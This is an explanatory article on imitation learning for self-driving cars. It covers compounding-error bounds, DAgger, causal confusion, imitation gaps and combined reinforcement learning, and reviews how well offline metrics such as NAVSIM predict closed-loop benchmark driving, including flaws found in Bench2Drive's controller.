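Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how bad this can get. Suppose a drive lasts $T$ decisions, and each has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations on the expert's drives. This is one minus the imitation rate at zero tolerance. Then:

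$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

To see why, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance of a mismatch at step $t$ of the expert's drive, so that the $\varepsilon_t$ add up to $T\varepsilon$. Until its first mismatch, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it has met the same situations at the same cost. The chance that the first mismatch comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, we allow for the worst, which is a cost of 1 at each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps:

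$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from how long the harm from a single mistake can last.

The bound needs few assumptions. Costs must lie in a fixed range, the drive must have a fixed length, and $\varepsilon$ must count every mismatch in the expert's situations. The bound assumes nothing about roads or cars, so it has to allow for a car that never recovers from a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that the extra cost does grow with $T^2$ in some problems.

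For most drives, though, the bound is too loose to be useful. At a 99.9% imitation rate ($\varepsilon = 0.1\%$), it allows an extra cost of 360 on a one-minute drive. Beyond 1,000 decisions, or 100 seconds, it exceeds $T$, the highest cost a drive of that length can have, and so guarantees nothing.

A policy can also do far better than the bound. Kieto's policy learned from 3.3 hours of simulated driving, mostly or entirely by CARLA's autopilot, and then reportedly drove for hours without a collision, making 20 decisions a second. The evidence is thin because Kieto observed these drives but did not measure them systematically, the car was alone on the road, and the simulator gave the policy the exact position of the lane ahead. The car also started slightly off-centre in the recordings, which may have taught the policy to make small corrections. Still, it seems a policy can often recover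 from small errors when staying in lane on an empty road.

### Collecting corrections with DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert driving and train a first policy on the log.
2. Let the policy drive and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

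The error rate now describes situations that the policy itself produces, which changes the bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mismatch rate in those situations. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

The proof replaces the expert's decisions with the policy's one at a time. If the policy makes the first ten decisions in one drive and the first eleven in another, with the expert making the rest, the two drives differ only in who makes the eleventh. If the policy agrees with the expert there, the cost is the same, and if it disagrees, the cost rises by at most $u$. Going from an all-expert drive to an all-policy drive takes $T$ such changes, which together add at most $uT\varepsilon$ on average.

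The result therefore depends on $u$. If the expert could always bring the car back within a second, $u$ would be about ten, and the extra cost would grow in proportion to the length of the drive. If one wrong action can crash the car into a lorry, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the growth is quadratic again. The new $\varepsilon$ may also be higher than the old one, because the policy now has to match the expert in awkward situations as well as on clean laps.

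Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The track floats in space, so a steering error can send the kart over the edge. A simple linear model learned from a human's steering and set the kart's steering five times a second. Adding more laps of the human's driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

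In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its data didn't show what to do when standing right next to one. The policy trained on that data never learned this and often got stuck next to obstacles.

The kart drove at a fixed speed on the same track in training and testing, and falling off did no harm. On a real road, step 2 means letting an unfinished policy make mistakes in traffic. Developers can instead use DART, a method Kieto describes, which adds noise to the expert's driving so that the log contains recoveries.

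### Errors inside the tolerance

Ross and Bagnell's bound requires exact matches, and two steering angles are almost never exactly equal. An imitation rate therefore counts any angle within a set tolerance as a match, but errors inside the tolerance can still add up. Suppose a policy points the car half a degree to the left of the expert's heading at every recorded moment. With a tolerance of one degree, its imitation rate is 100%. At 15 m/s, a car that stays half a degree off drifts 13 centimetres to the left every second and uses up 80 centimetres of clearance in about six seconds. The policy may steer back as the lane marking gets closer, but the imitation rate doesn't show whether it will.

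Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow much faster than quadratically, even in stable systems, where the effect of a small disturbance dies away by itself. They construct problems in which every smooth, deterministic policy learned from expert data alone makes errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps, relative to its error on the expert's data.

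The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The learner has too little data to work out which system it controls. Applying no control would be safe in both systems, but it would be a poor copy of either expert. A policy that copies closely enough to score well destabilises one of the two systems. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually worked better than any learned policy.

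The systems are deliberately hard cases rather than models of a car, so the result doesn't show that steering errors normally grow this way. Simchowitz and colleagues also find that ordinary imitation is enough if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. Action chunking, in which the policy carries out several actions before taking a new observation, also helped in their simulations. The drawback for driving is that a car at 20 m/s travels ten metres during half a second without a new observation.

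Longer tasks are less of a problem for imitation when the choices are discrete, such as moves in chess. Simchowitz and colleagues cite Foster and others, who found in 2024 that with a suitable training loss, imitation need not get worse as the task gets longer.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Covariate shift does more damage when a policy relies on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network trained on driving recordings that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This works well on the recordings, since a driver who is braking usually continues for a while. On the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the light can't prompt it to start braking.

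The driver's previous action is a similar cue. If a driver switches between accelerating, braking and holding speed once every ten seconds on average, a policy that makes ten decisions a second and always repeats the driver's previous action matches the driver 99% of the time without using any information about the road. In a closed-loop test, the previous action is the policy's own, so the policy repeats its first action for the whole test, and a car that starts out parked never moves.

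Such a failure is hard to spot because braking is rare. The brake was on in only 2% of Kieto's training data, so a policy that never braked would match the expert's braking decisions 98% of the time.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in video games and simple control tasks. One policy could see the previous action, shown in the games as a symbol on the screen, and another could not. Both predicted the expert's actions on unseen recordings almost perfectly. But the policy that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other or never matched it. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better than the other policy but played worse.

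They also reproduce a driving result by Wang and others, from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's past path as an input, and the other did not. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the expert, so lower is better:

| Input | Perplexity on unseen recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
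| Without past path | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The better predictor had nearly twice as many collisions, but the ranges overlap. The comparison also doesn't show that a shortcut caused the difference, because an extra input can make a policy fragile in other ways. The tests with the added symbol are stronger evidence because the two policies differed in only one way.

Driving policies often receive the vehicle's own speed and recent motion, known as ego status, which makes a similar shortcut possible. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, warn that a policy trained by imitation may merely extend the car's past path into the future. They cite a 2024 paper by Li and others, *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, on tests with the nuScenes driving recordings. On a straight road at a steady speed, extending the past path gives a displacement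 error close to zero. If the expert brakes at 3 m/s² for a stopped car, the same rule puts the ego vehicle 24 metres too far forward after four seconds. In a test made up mostly of steady driving, this error will have little effect on the average.

The simplest remedy is to hide the cue. Kieto's policy doesn't receive its past controls, and during training Bansal and others randomly blanked out inputs that might reveal past actions. But hiding a car's recent motion also removes useful information. De Haan and colleagues instead train one policy that can work with any subset of its inputs. They then find the right subset by asking an expert about selected situations or by letting the policy drive and scoring the results. They report needing far fewer expert answers than DAgger. Both ways of finding the subset need information beyond the log, because recordings alone generally can't separate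 a cause from something that accompanies it.

De Haan and colleagues note that Codevilla and others later found the same confusion in realistic driving tests. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the brake-light case differently, with the hazard as a hidden common cause that makes the driver brake and so also turns the light on. On that description, covering the light helps only if the policy can see the hazard.

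### When the expert sees more than the policy

If the policy can't see the hazard, DAgger may not help either, because the policy's inputs would contain nothing it could link to the expert's corrections. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner in this position will inevitably make some mistakes, and that it has to interact with its environment instead of only studying demonstrations.

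*IGDrivSim* illustrates this imitation gap with a maze. The expert always knows where the goal is and goes straight to it, while the policy sees only a small area around itself. The policy would need to explore, but it can't learn to do so by copying an expert that never explores. Copying works when the expert and the policy have the same view, whether full or restricted.

The driving test uses Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, with 152,808 training scenes and 44,097 test scenes of about nine seconds each. One policy received everything in the recording, and five others had restricted or noisy views. For each view, one version learned by imitation alone, and another also learned by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. The table gives the percentage of scenes with at least one such event:

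| Policy's view | Collision, imitation only | Collision, with penalty | Off road, imitation only | Off road, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.24 | 21.17 | 7.78 | 6.69 |
| Own position noisy (standard deviation 3 m) | 22.26 | 20.94 | 8.73 | 7.25 |
| Other vehicles hidden 70% of the time | 23.00 | 21.70 | 7.96 | 6.85 |
| Circle of 6 m | 23.47 | 22.73 | 5.73 | 4.49 |
| Circle of 4 m | 24.30 | 24.25 | 7.18 | 4.28 |
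| Cone of 4 m | 25.16 | 24.65 | 8.34 | 7.00 |

The added restrictions explain only a small part of the collisions. A car that sees four metres ahead can hardly brake in time for anything at city speeds, yet its collision rate was only three percentage points higher than with the full view. The other 22% must have other causes, such as covariate shift or the fact that replayed traffic doesn't react to the ego vehicle. The policy with the full view may also have made little use of what it saw further away. More information didn't always help, since the policy left the road less often with the six-metre circle than with the full view.

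*IGDrivSim* treats even the full view as having an imitation gap, because a human driver also hears horns and other traffic. The penalty may have reduced this gap, or it may have worked only because it punished crashes, which imitation does not. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and the collision rate fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Policies trained with the penalty learned to brake hard when a road edge or another vehicle came into view. A driver who sees further ahead brakes earlier and more gently. With its view limited to the cone, the policy trained with the penalty strayed further from the expert's path than the pure imitator did, but spent less time in collision or off the road. Its hard braking would lower its imitation rate, even though braking that way suits how far it can see.

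### Adding a penalty for crashes

*Imitation Is Not Enough*, from 2022, had already combined imitation with a safety penalty on a large scale. It used driving data from a fleet of vehicles in San Francisco, divided into ten-second segments. A classifier estimated how likely each segment was to produce a collision or near miss when an existing planner drove it in simulation. The researchers used these estimates to select the hardest 1% and 10% of segments.

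They compared four ways of training. Open-loop imitation copies the expert's actions on the log. In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in a simulator and learns to produce drives that resemble the expert's. The other two were reinforcement learning alone, with penalties for getting too close to other vehicles or the road edge, and a combination of those penalties with open-loop imitation. A failure is a segment with at least one collision or departure from the road. These are the failure rates after training on the hardest 10% of segments:

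| Training | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments | Progress relative to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop imitation | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Open-loop imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of segments, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than closed-loop imitation and 55% fewer than open-loop imitation. Across all segments, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combined method, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The combined policy covered 12% less of the route than the recorded driver, so some of its safety may come from driving more slowly.

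The choice of training data also mattered. Open-loop imitation failed on 9.74% of the hardest segments when trained on the full dataset. Training on the hardest 10% reduced this to 5.79%, even without a penalty for crashes. Training on only the hardest 1% gave 7.66%, presumably because too few examples of ordinary driving remained.

All these failure rates are high. At 3.64%, open-loop imitation fails about once every five minutes of simulated driving. Some of these failures come from the simulator's replayed traffic. The researchers examined 40 failures from closed-loop imitation and 40 from the combined method. In 15 of the combined method's failures, the ego vehicle had moved away from its recorded path and another vehicle hit it. The same happened in six of closed-loop imitation's failures. Closed-loop imitation's failures more often involved clipping an object or leaving the road.

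### RAD: practice in reconstructed streets

Policies in these simulators receive positions and speeds instead of camera images. Gao and colleagues used 3D Gaussian splatting to rebuild real streets from recordings, so that the simulator can render what the cameras would see from the car's new position. They first trained their policy to imitate 2,000 hours of human driving. They then trained it in 3,968 reconstructed scenes of dense, risky traffic, with penalties for hitting moving or fixed objects and for straying too far from the expert's path or heading.

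During this practice stage, Gao and colleagues alternated between reinforcement learning and further imitation. They tried several ratios and tested each policy on 337 other scenes. The numbers of scenes below follow from the published collision rates:

| Reinforcement learning steps per imitation step | Collision rate | Scenes with a collision (approx.) | Average distance from expert's path |
|---|---|---|---|
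| Imitation only | 22.9% | 77 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 46 | 0.274 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 30 | 0.257 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 42 | 0.323 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.3% | 48 | 0.345 |

The policy trained only by imitation stayed closest to the expert's path but crashed most often. Part of its closeness may be an artefact, because Gao and colleagues stop measuring the distance once the car crashes or strays too far, so a policy that crashes early has less time to drift. The difference between 77 and 30 collisions is too large to be chance, but the difference between 30 and 42 could be chance, so the best ratio is uncertain.

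Gao and colleagues claim a collision rate three times lower than that of imitation-based methods. This compares *RAD*, at 8.9%, with VADv2, the best of three earlier models they tested, at 27.0%. *RAD*'s rate is 2.6 times lower than that of their own imitation-only version. The traffic in their scenes is again replayed. They also chose the scenes for their risk, so 8.9% is a poor guide to the collision rate in ordinary driving. The self-play policies described earlier also collided less often than the model that drove most like people.

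Closed-loop practice alone doesn't explain *RAD*'s improvement. When Gao and colleagues removed the penalty for hitting moving objects and kept the other three, the policy still practised in closed loop. It stayed almost as close to the expert's path as the imitation-only policy, with a deviation of 0.241, but its collision rate was 23.8%, slightly higher than with imitation alone.

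## How well offline scores predict driving in simulation

An offline score, computed from recordings, can replace a driving test only if policies that score better offline also drive better. Researchers check this by scoring the same policies offline and in a closed-loop simulator, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of results. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together along a straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. A rank correlation compares only the order of the policies. All correlations below are positive when better offline scores go with better driving.

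### Steering errors and completed trips

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 steering networks, varying the amount of data, network depth, loss function and other settings. They evaluated each network at up to 11 stages of training. In the closed-loop test, each network made 25 trips in moving traffic, in a simulated town and weather that were not in its training data. The networks controlled only the steering, and the expert program controlled the throttle and brake.

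| Offline measure | Recordings | Correlation with share of trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared steering error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared steering error | Front camera, expert's steering disturbed at times | 0.54 |
| Squared steering error | Front and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute steering error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Same class as the expert (left, straight, right) | Front camera | 0.65 |
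| Within a set fraction of the expert's angle | Front camera | 0.64 |

On ordinary recordings, squared error accounts for only about 15% of the variation in trips completed ($0.39^2$). The imitation rates in the last two rows did better, but the largest improvement came from using images from the side cameras. These cameras point 30 degrees to the left and right, so they show roughly what the front camera would see if the car had turned away from its path. A network that steers correctly from those images can probably recover from its own errors, an ability that ordinary recordings don't test.

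Codevilla and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their correlations. With 45 independent networks, the 95% interval would be about 0.11 to 0.61 for a correlation of 0.39, and about 0.62 to 0.87 for 0.77. These intervals are only a rough guide, because they measured the same networks repeatedly. They also dropped the half with the worst offline scores, which narrows the range of scores and usually lowers a correlation.

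The size of an imitation rate is also a poor predictor of driving performance by itself. One network completed 96% of its trips in the training town, although its steering was within 10% of the expert's angle at only 11% of recorded moments. On a straight road the expert's angle is close to zero, so a 10% margin allows almost no deviation. In the new town, two networks that differed only in their loss function had imitation rates of 4.7% and 5.6% but completed 20% and 52% of their trips.

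Developers mostly use offline scores to choose between versions of a policy, so Codevilla and colleagues also tested how well the scores work for that. In 12 comparisons, the network with the lowest squared error drove best in six, while choosing at random would have been right in about five. Choosing by relative imitation rate was right in ten.

Of two networks with similar prediction error, one crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. Their steering on the recordings was much the same, except that the first network made one large error in a turn, the kind of error that averages easily hide. On a large set of real dashcam videos, three other networks matched the driver's action 78% to 83% of the time overall and about 90% on straight roads, but only 32% to 51% in turns.

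*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner and others, 2023) used nuPlan, a benchmark with both open-loop and closed-loop tests built from real recordings. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Dauner and others found that displacement error, too, had no meaningful correlation with closed-loop driving. In the 2023 nuPlan competition, the top method in the open-loop ranking drove poorly in closed loop.

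### Weighting errors by uncertainty

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* repeats the 2018 experiment under harder conditions. The researchers tested 82 versions of one policy, TransFuser, with different image-processing networks, sensors and lengths of training. TransFuser learns by imitation and usually combines camera images with laser scans. To get a wider range of driving quality, the researchers also switched off 10% to 30% of the network at random during some tests. Each version drove 36 routes in CARLA, averaging 1.5 km, and received a driving score that combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

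The imitation rates that had worked best in 2018 did worse here. The relative imitation rate had a correlation of 0.56 with the driving score, and the rate that classified steering as left, straight or right had a correlation of 0.22. The classes were divided at half of full steering, which probably put nearly every moment in the "straight" class. Final displacement error predicted driving better than either rate.

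The researchers propose a measure that gives more weight to moments when the policy is unsure. They run the policy several times on the same input with random parts of the network switched off. If the answers vary a lot, the policy is uncertain. With $u_i$ as the variance of the answers at moment $i$, and $L_t$ as an ordinary error such as the absolute or squared difference from the expert's action, the uncertainty-weighted error is:

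$$\text{UWE} = \sum_t \beta_t\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\gamma}\,L_t(a_i,\hat a_i)$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly uncertainty counts, and the weights $\beta_t$ combine the different errors. This measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with about 0.61 for the best earlier measure. It accounts for about half of the variation in the driving score.

With 82 independent policies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.69 would run from about 0.56 to 0.79, which includes 0.61. The real uncertainty is larger, because many of the 82 are the same network at different stages of training. The researchers tuned the weights $\beta_t$ and don't describe testing them on policies left out of the tuning. Including deliberately damaged networks also makes driving easier to predict from offline scores, since a policy with 30% of its network switched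 off will tend to do badly both offline and in simulation.

A smaller experiment in the same paper helps explain why the measure works. When the researchers applied one network's uncertainty values to all the policies, the correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on the network. So a policy's own uncertainty matters less than knowing which moments are difficult. The measure works much like an imitation rate that gives extra weight to critical decisions, except that a network identifies those decisions and nobody has to label them.

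The researchers also tested uncertainty-weighted error on small remote-controlled vehicles. It predicted driving best in short tests with traffic lights and crossing objects, but on longer routes across a pedestrian plaza, ordinary absolute error correlated more strongly with the driving score.

### What NAVSIM and Bench2Drive measure

NAVSIM, introduced earlier, checks a planned path against replayed traffic and doesn't reward closeness to the expert. The plan covers four seconds, and the policy cannot revise it on the way. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give the marking rules for the five parts of its PDM Score:

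| Part | What earns full marks | Possible values | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | No collision that counts as the ego vehicle's fault, such as hitting something with its front | 0, ½ or 1 | Multiplies the rest |
| Drivable area | Every corner of the car stays on the road | 0 or 1 | Multiplies the rest |
| Time-to-collision | Never 0.9 seconds or less | 0 or 1 | 5/12 of the rest |
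| Progress | As much as a strong rule-based planner could safely make | 0 to 1 | 5/12 of the rest |
| Comfort | Acceleration and similar quantities stay within limits set from human driving | 0 or 1 | 2/12 of the rest |

The value of ½ applies when a plan hits one static object, such as a traffic cone. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and passes every other check scores 92%. A plan that stands still on a clear road can score 58%, with no marks for progress and full marks for everything else.

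Bench2Drive, the closed-loop test mentioned earlier, runs in CARLA, and each of its 220 routes contains a difficult situation. A route's score is the percentage completed, $RC_i$, multiplied by a penalty factor $p$ for every infraction. The driving score is the average over all $n$ routes:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i \prod_j p_j^{(i)}$$

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits another vehicle but finishes the route scores 60, while one that stops halfway without hitting anything scores 50, so a high driving score doesn't necessarily mean few crashes. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes completed without any infraction.

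### Eight policies on both benchmarks

Wang and colleagues collected published results for policies that had been through both tests. Eight had complete figures:

| Policy | NAVSIM collision part | NAVSIM progress part | PDM Score | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16% |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 | 30% |
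| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 | 31% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 | 50% |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 | 50% |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60% |

The rank correlation between PDM Score and driving score is 0.90, and the two benchmarks agree on the better policy in 25 of 28 pairs. This correlation is the best result for any offline score in these studies, but with only eight policies, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98.

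All three ranking disagreements are among the five policies with the highest PDM Scores. SafeDrive ranks above Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 on NAVSIM but below both on Bench2Drive, and DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 swap first and second place. Without the three weakest policies, the rank correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.6. SafeDrive and SparseDriveV2 are only 0.4 points apart on NAVSIM but 22 points apart on Bench2Drive. NAVSIM is therefore much less useful for choosing between two strong policies than the correlation of 0.90 suggests.

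Wang and colleagues say SafeDrive loses points on Bench2Drive because its caution makes it drive too slowly, but their figures don't fit this explanation well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two policies that overtook it on Bench2Drive. The researchers also say they used the version of Bench2Drive's scoring that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. An older version deducts points for slow driving and gives Hydra-NeXt a driving score of 65.9 instead of 73.9.

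In each of the three disagreements, the policy with the higher PDM Score also did better on collisions, drivable area, time-to-collision and progress, so reweighting NAVSIM's parts could not remove the disagreement. NAVSIM's four-second test did not detect what made that policy drive worse in CARLA.

Among the parts of the PDM Score, progress had the highest rank correlation with the driving score, at 0.83, and collisions the lowest, at 0.45. Multiplying only the drivable-area and progress parts ranks the eight policies the same as the full PDM Score does, so the collision part doesn't change the ranking. These results don't show that collisions are unimportant, because the policies' collision scores all lie between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little to rank them by, and the interval for the 0.45 correlation runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9.

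The policies also differ in their networks, sensors and training data, and newer ones tend to be better at everything. This would produce a correlation even if the two benchmarks tested quite different skills. Closed-loop scores in CARLA vary by about five points when the same policy repeats the test, and most of the published scores come from a single run. The gaps behind the three disagreements are six to nine points.

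NAVSIM has since extended its score with checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. Wang and colleagues list both this extended score and a driving score for five policies, and the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.4. Five policies are too few to show that the extended score is a worse predictor, but the figure of 0.90 applies only to the original score.

### Why a safety check predicts better than distance

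Wang and colleagues also compared ordinary displacement error with driving scores for seven policies. They report a weak rank correlation of 0.36, but the figures in their table give 0.14. With only seven policies, neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero. Only three of the seven are among the eight NAVSIM policies, so neither value is directly comparable with 0.90. Across those three, from UniAD to Hydra-MDP to Hydra-NeXt, displacement error gets worse (0.73, 0.82, 0.92) while both the PDM Score and the driving score improve.

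This is partly because NAVSIM accepts any safe path and takes account of direction. In the earlier lorry example, NAVSIM would give most of its marks to the plan that stops two metres early and none to the plan that hits the lorry. Like NAVSIM, Bench2Drive multiplies its score by a penalty for collisions and rewards progress, so the two scores treat many mistakes similarly.

NAVSIM's choice of recordings also helps. Dauner and colleagues removed moments at which a car could score more than 80 by driving straight ahead at constant speed, and moments at which the human driver scored less than 80. Before this filtering, driving straight at constant speed earned an average PDM Score of 78.7, compared with 90.9 for human drivers, so a policy that ignores the road looked almost competent. On the filtered training recordings, the scores were 22.4 and 94.9. The filter also raises the human average,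 because it removes most of the moments at which the humans did badly.

To test the PDM Score, Dauner and colleagues ran a much larger set of planners in nuPlan, including 114 learned ones and 37 that follow simple rules. *Scalable Offline Metrics* reports that the PDM Score matched closed-loop results better than displacement error did. Some of that agreement arises because the PDM Score closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score. In the CARLA test with 82 policies, the PDM Score predicted driving less well than it had in nuPlan, and less well than uncertainty-weighted error did.

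NAVSIM misses a lot because it scores only a four-second plan among road users who can't react. For example, a sharp cut-in can pass its checks even though another driver might react by swerving into someone else. Small habits can also add up over a long route. Wang and colleagues describe a car that drives slightly too slowly and loses few points in four seconds, but then misses a green light and waits through the whole red phase. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat NAVSIM scores as proxy evidence. They recommend that developers report a score from real recordings alongside one from a closed-loop test in which other road users react.

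### Good within a family, poor across families

The best evidence for plain imitation error comes from comparing versions of one model. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Baniodeh, Goel and others at Waymo, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. It found that as a single family of models grew with more data and computing, offline loss and closed-loop failures followed a power law. Wang and colleagues give its form as:

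$$\eta(C) = aC^{b} + K$$

Here $\eta$ is the loss or failure rate and $C is apparently the training compute. The exponent $b$ is negative, so $\eta$ falls as the models grow, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a floor $K$. If both loss and failures fall this way, a developer who sees the loss drop can expect fewer failures.

Wang and colleagues add that the relationship breaks down across different architectures, though they give no figures for this. It is easy to see how it could. The numbers below are assumed:

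| Policy | Offline error | Closed-loop failures |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, small | 1.0 m | 12% |
| Family A, medium | 0.8 m | 9% |
| Family A, large | 0.6 m | 6% |
| Family B, small | 1.4 m | 8% |
| Family B, medium | 1.2 m | 5% |
| Family B, large | 1.0 m | 2% |

Within each family, lower error always goes with fewer failures, and the correlation is exactly 1, but across all six policies it is 0. The small model in family A and the large one in family B both have an error of one metre, but the family A model fails six times as often. Family B might, for example, have been trained to recover from mistakes, which would reduce failures without bringing its plans closer to the expert's.

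Changing the training can have the same effect even if the network stays the same. In the *RAD* experiments, training with the full set of penalties reduced collisions but took the car further from the expert's path. Offline scores are therefore most trustworthy for comparing versions of one policy trained in the same way, and least so for comparing policies from different companies. The PDM Score's 0.90 is encouraging because it comes from policies with different designs.

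*DriveHierarchy* (2026) tests a different kind of offline score on 15 models that process images and text. The models answered 14,000 questions about recorded traffic scenes, such as how far away a car is or what it will do next, and then drove in 100 simulated scenarios. The rough intervals below assume 15 independent models:

| Offline questions | Rank correlation with closed-loop score | Rough 95% interval |
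|---|---|---|
| Recognising and locating things in one image | 0.664 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Combining several cameras, moments or objects | 0.596 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Predicting what happens next | 0.418 | −0.1 to 0.8 |

The first two correlations are probably real, but the third could be chance. None of them involves agreement with an expert's actions, so they support offline testing in general but not imitation rate. Most of the models could also hardly drive, so much of the ranking separates models that failed almost completely. Average closed-loop scores ranged from 0.017 to 12.6, apparently out of 100, and nine of the 15 models scored below 1.3.

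The researchers also tried to improve driving by training one of the models, Qwen3-VL 8B, on the questions it answered worst, without training it to drive.

| Extra training on | Change in average offline score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.9 |
| Distances and locating objects | +2.1 | 4.9 |
| Counting across cameras and relative positions | +0.4 | 5.2 |
| Predicting what happens next | +7.1 | 4.6 |
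| All of these | +20.9 | 8.0 |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the offline skills and the driving improved. However, the three narrower kinds of training improved driving by about the same amount, although their effects on the offline score differed by a factor of 17, so perhaps any practice with traffic scenes would have helped. With all the extra training, the model's offline score rose to about 66, compared with 49.5 for Gemma 3 27B, but Gemma still drove better, with a closed-loop score of 12.6.

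### Flaws in the closed-loop test

The closed-loop score, which these studies treat as the right answer, can also be wrong. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, examined the software that runs Bench2Drive. Many policies output a path, and a controller turns it into steering. Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes ignores the policy's path and steers towards the next point on the planned route. In some scenarios, it did this in more than half of all frames. This can correct a policy that is drifting off course, which hides the kind of error that a closed-loop test is supposed to reveal. It can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

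Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found that the test placed the route point much further away than in the policies' training data. For UniAD the typical distance was 65 metres, compared with 5 metres in training. They corrected both problems and tested two well-known policies on ten routes:

| Version of the test | UniAD driving score | VAD driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.4 | 52.4 |
| Controller never overrides the policy's steering | 19.8 | 52.5 |
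| Route point also placed as in training | 26.1 | 59.3 |

UniAD lost nearly two-thirds of its score when it had to do its own steering, while VAD's score hardly changed. A car that ignored its cameras, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the route point scored 48.6 in the default test, so the default scores are weak evidence that either policy used its cameras. With only ten routes, VAD's seven-point gain in the last row could be noise, but UniAD's drop is much too large to be noise.

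On all 220 routes, the corrected scores are 37.6 for UniAD and 46.2 for VAD. Wang and colleagues list the published scores as 45.8 and 42.4, so the corrections reverse the order of the two policies. The rank correlation stays at 0.90, because VAD isn't among the eight policies it covers and UniAD was already last among them. SparseDriveV2 doesn't use the default controller, and Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reproduced its score to within two points. They did not test the other six policies.

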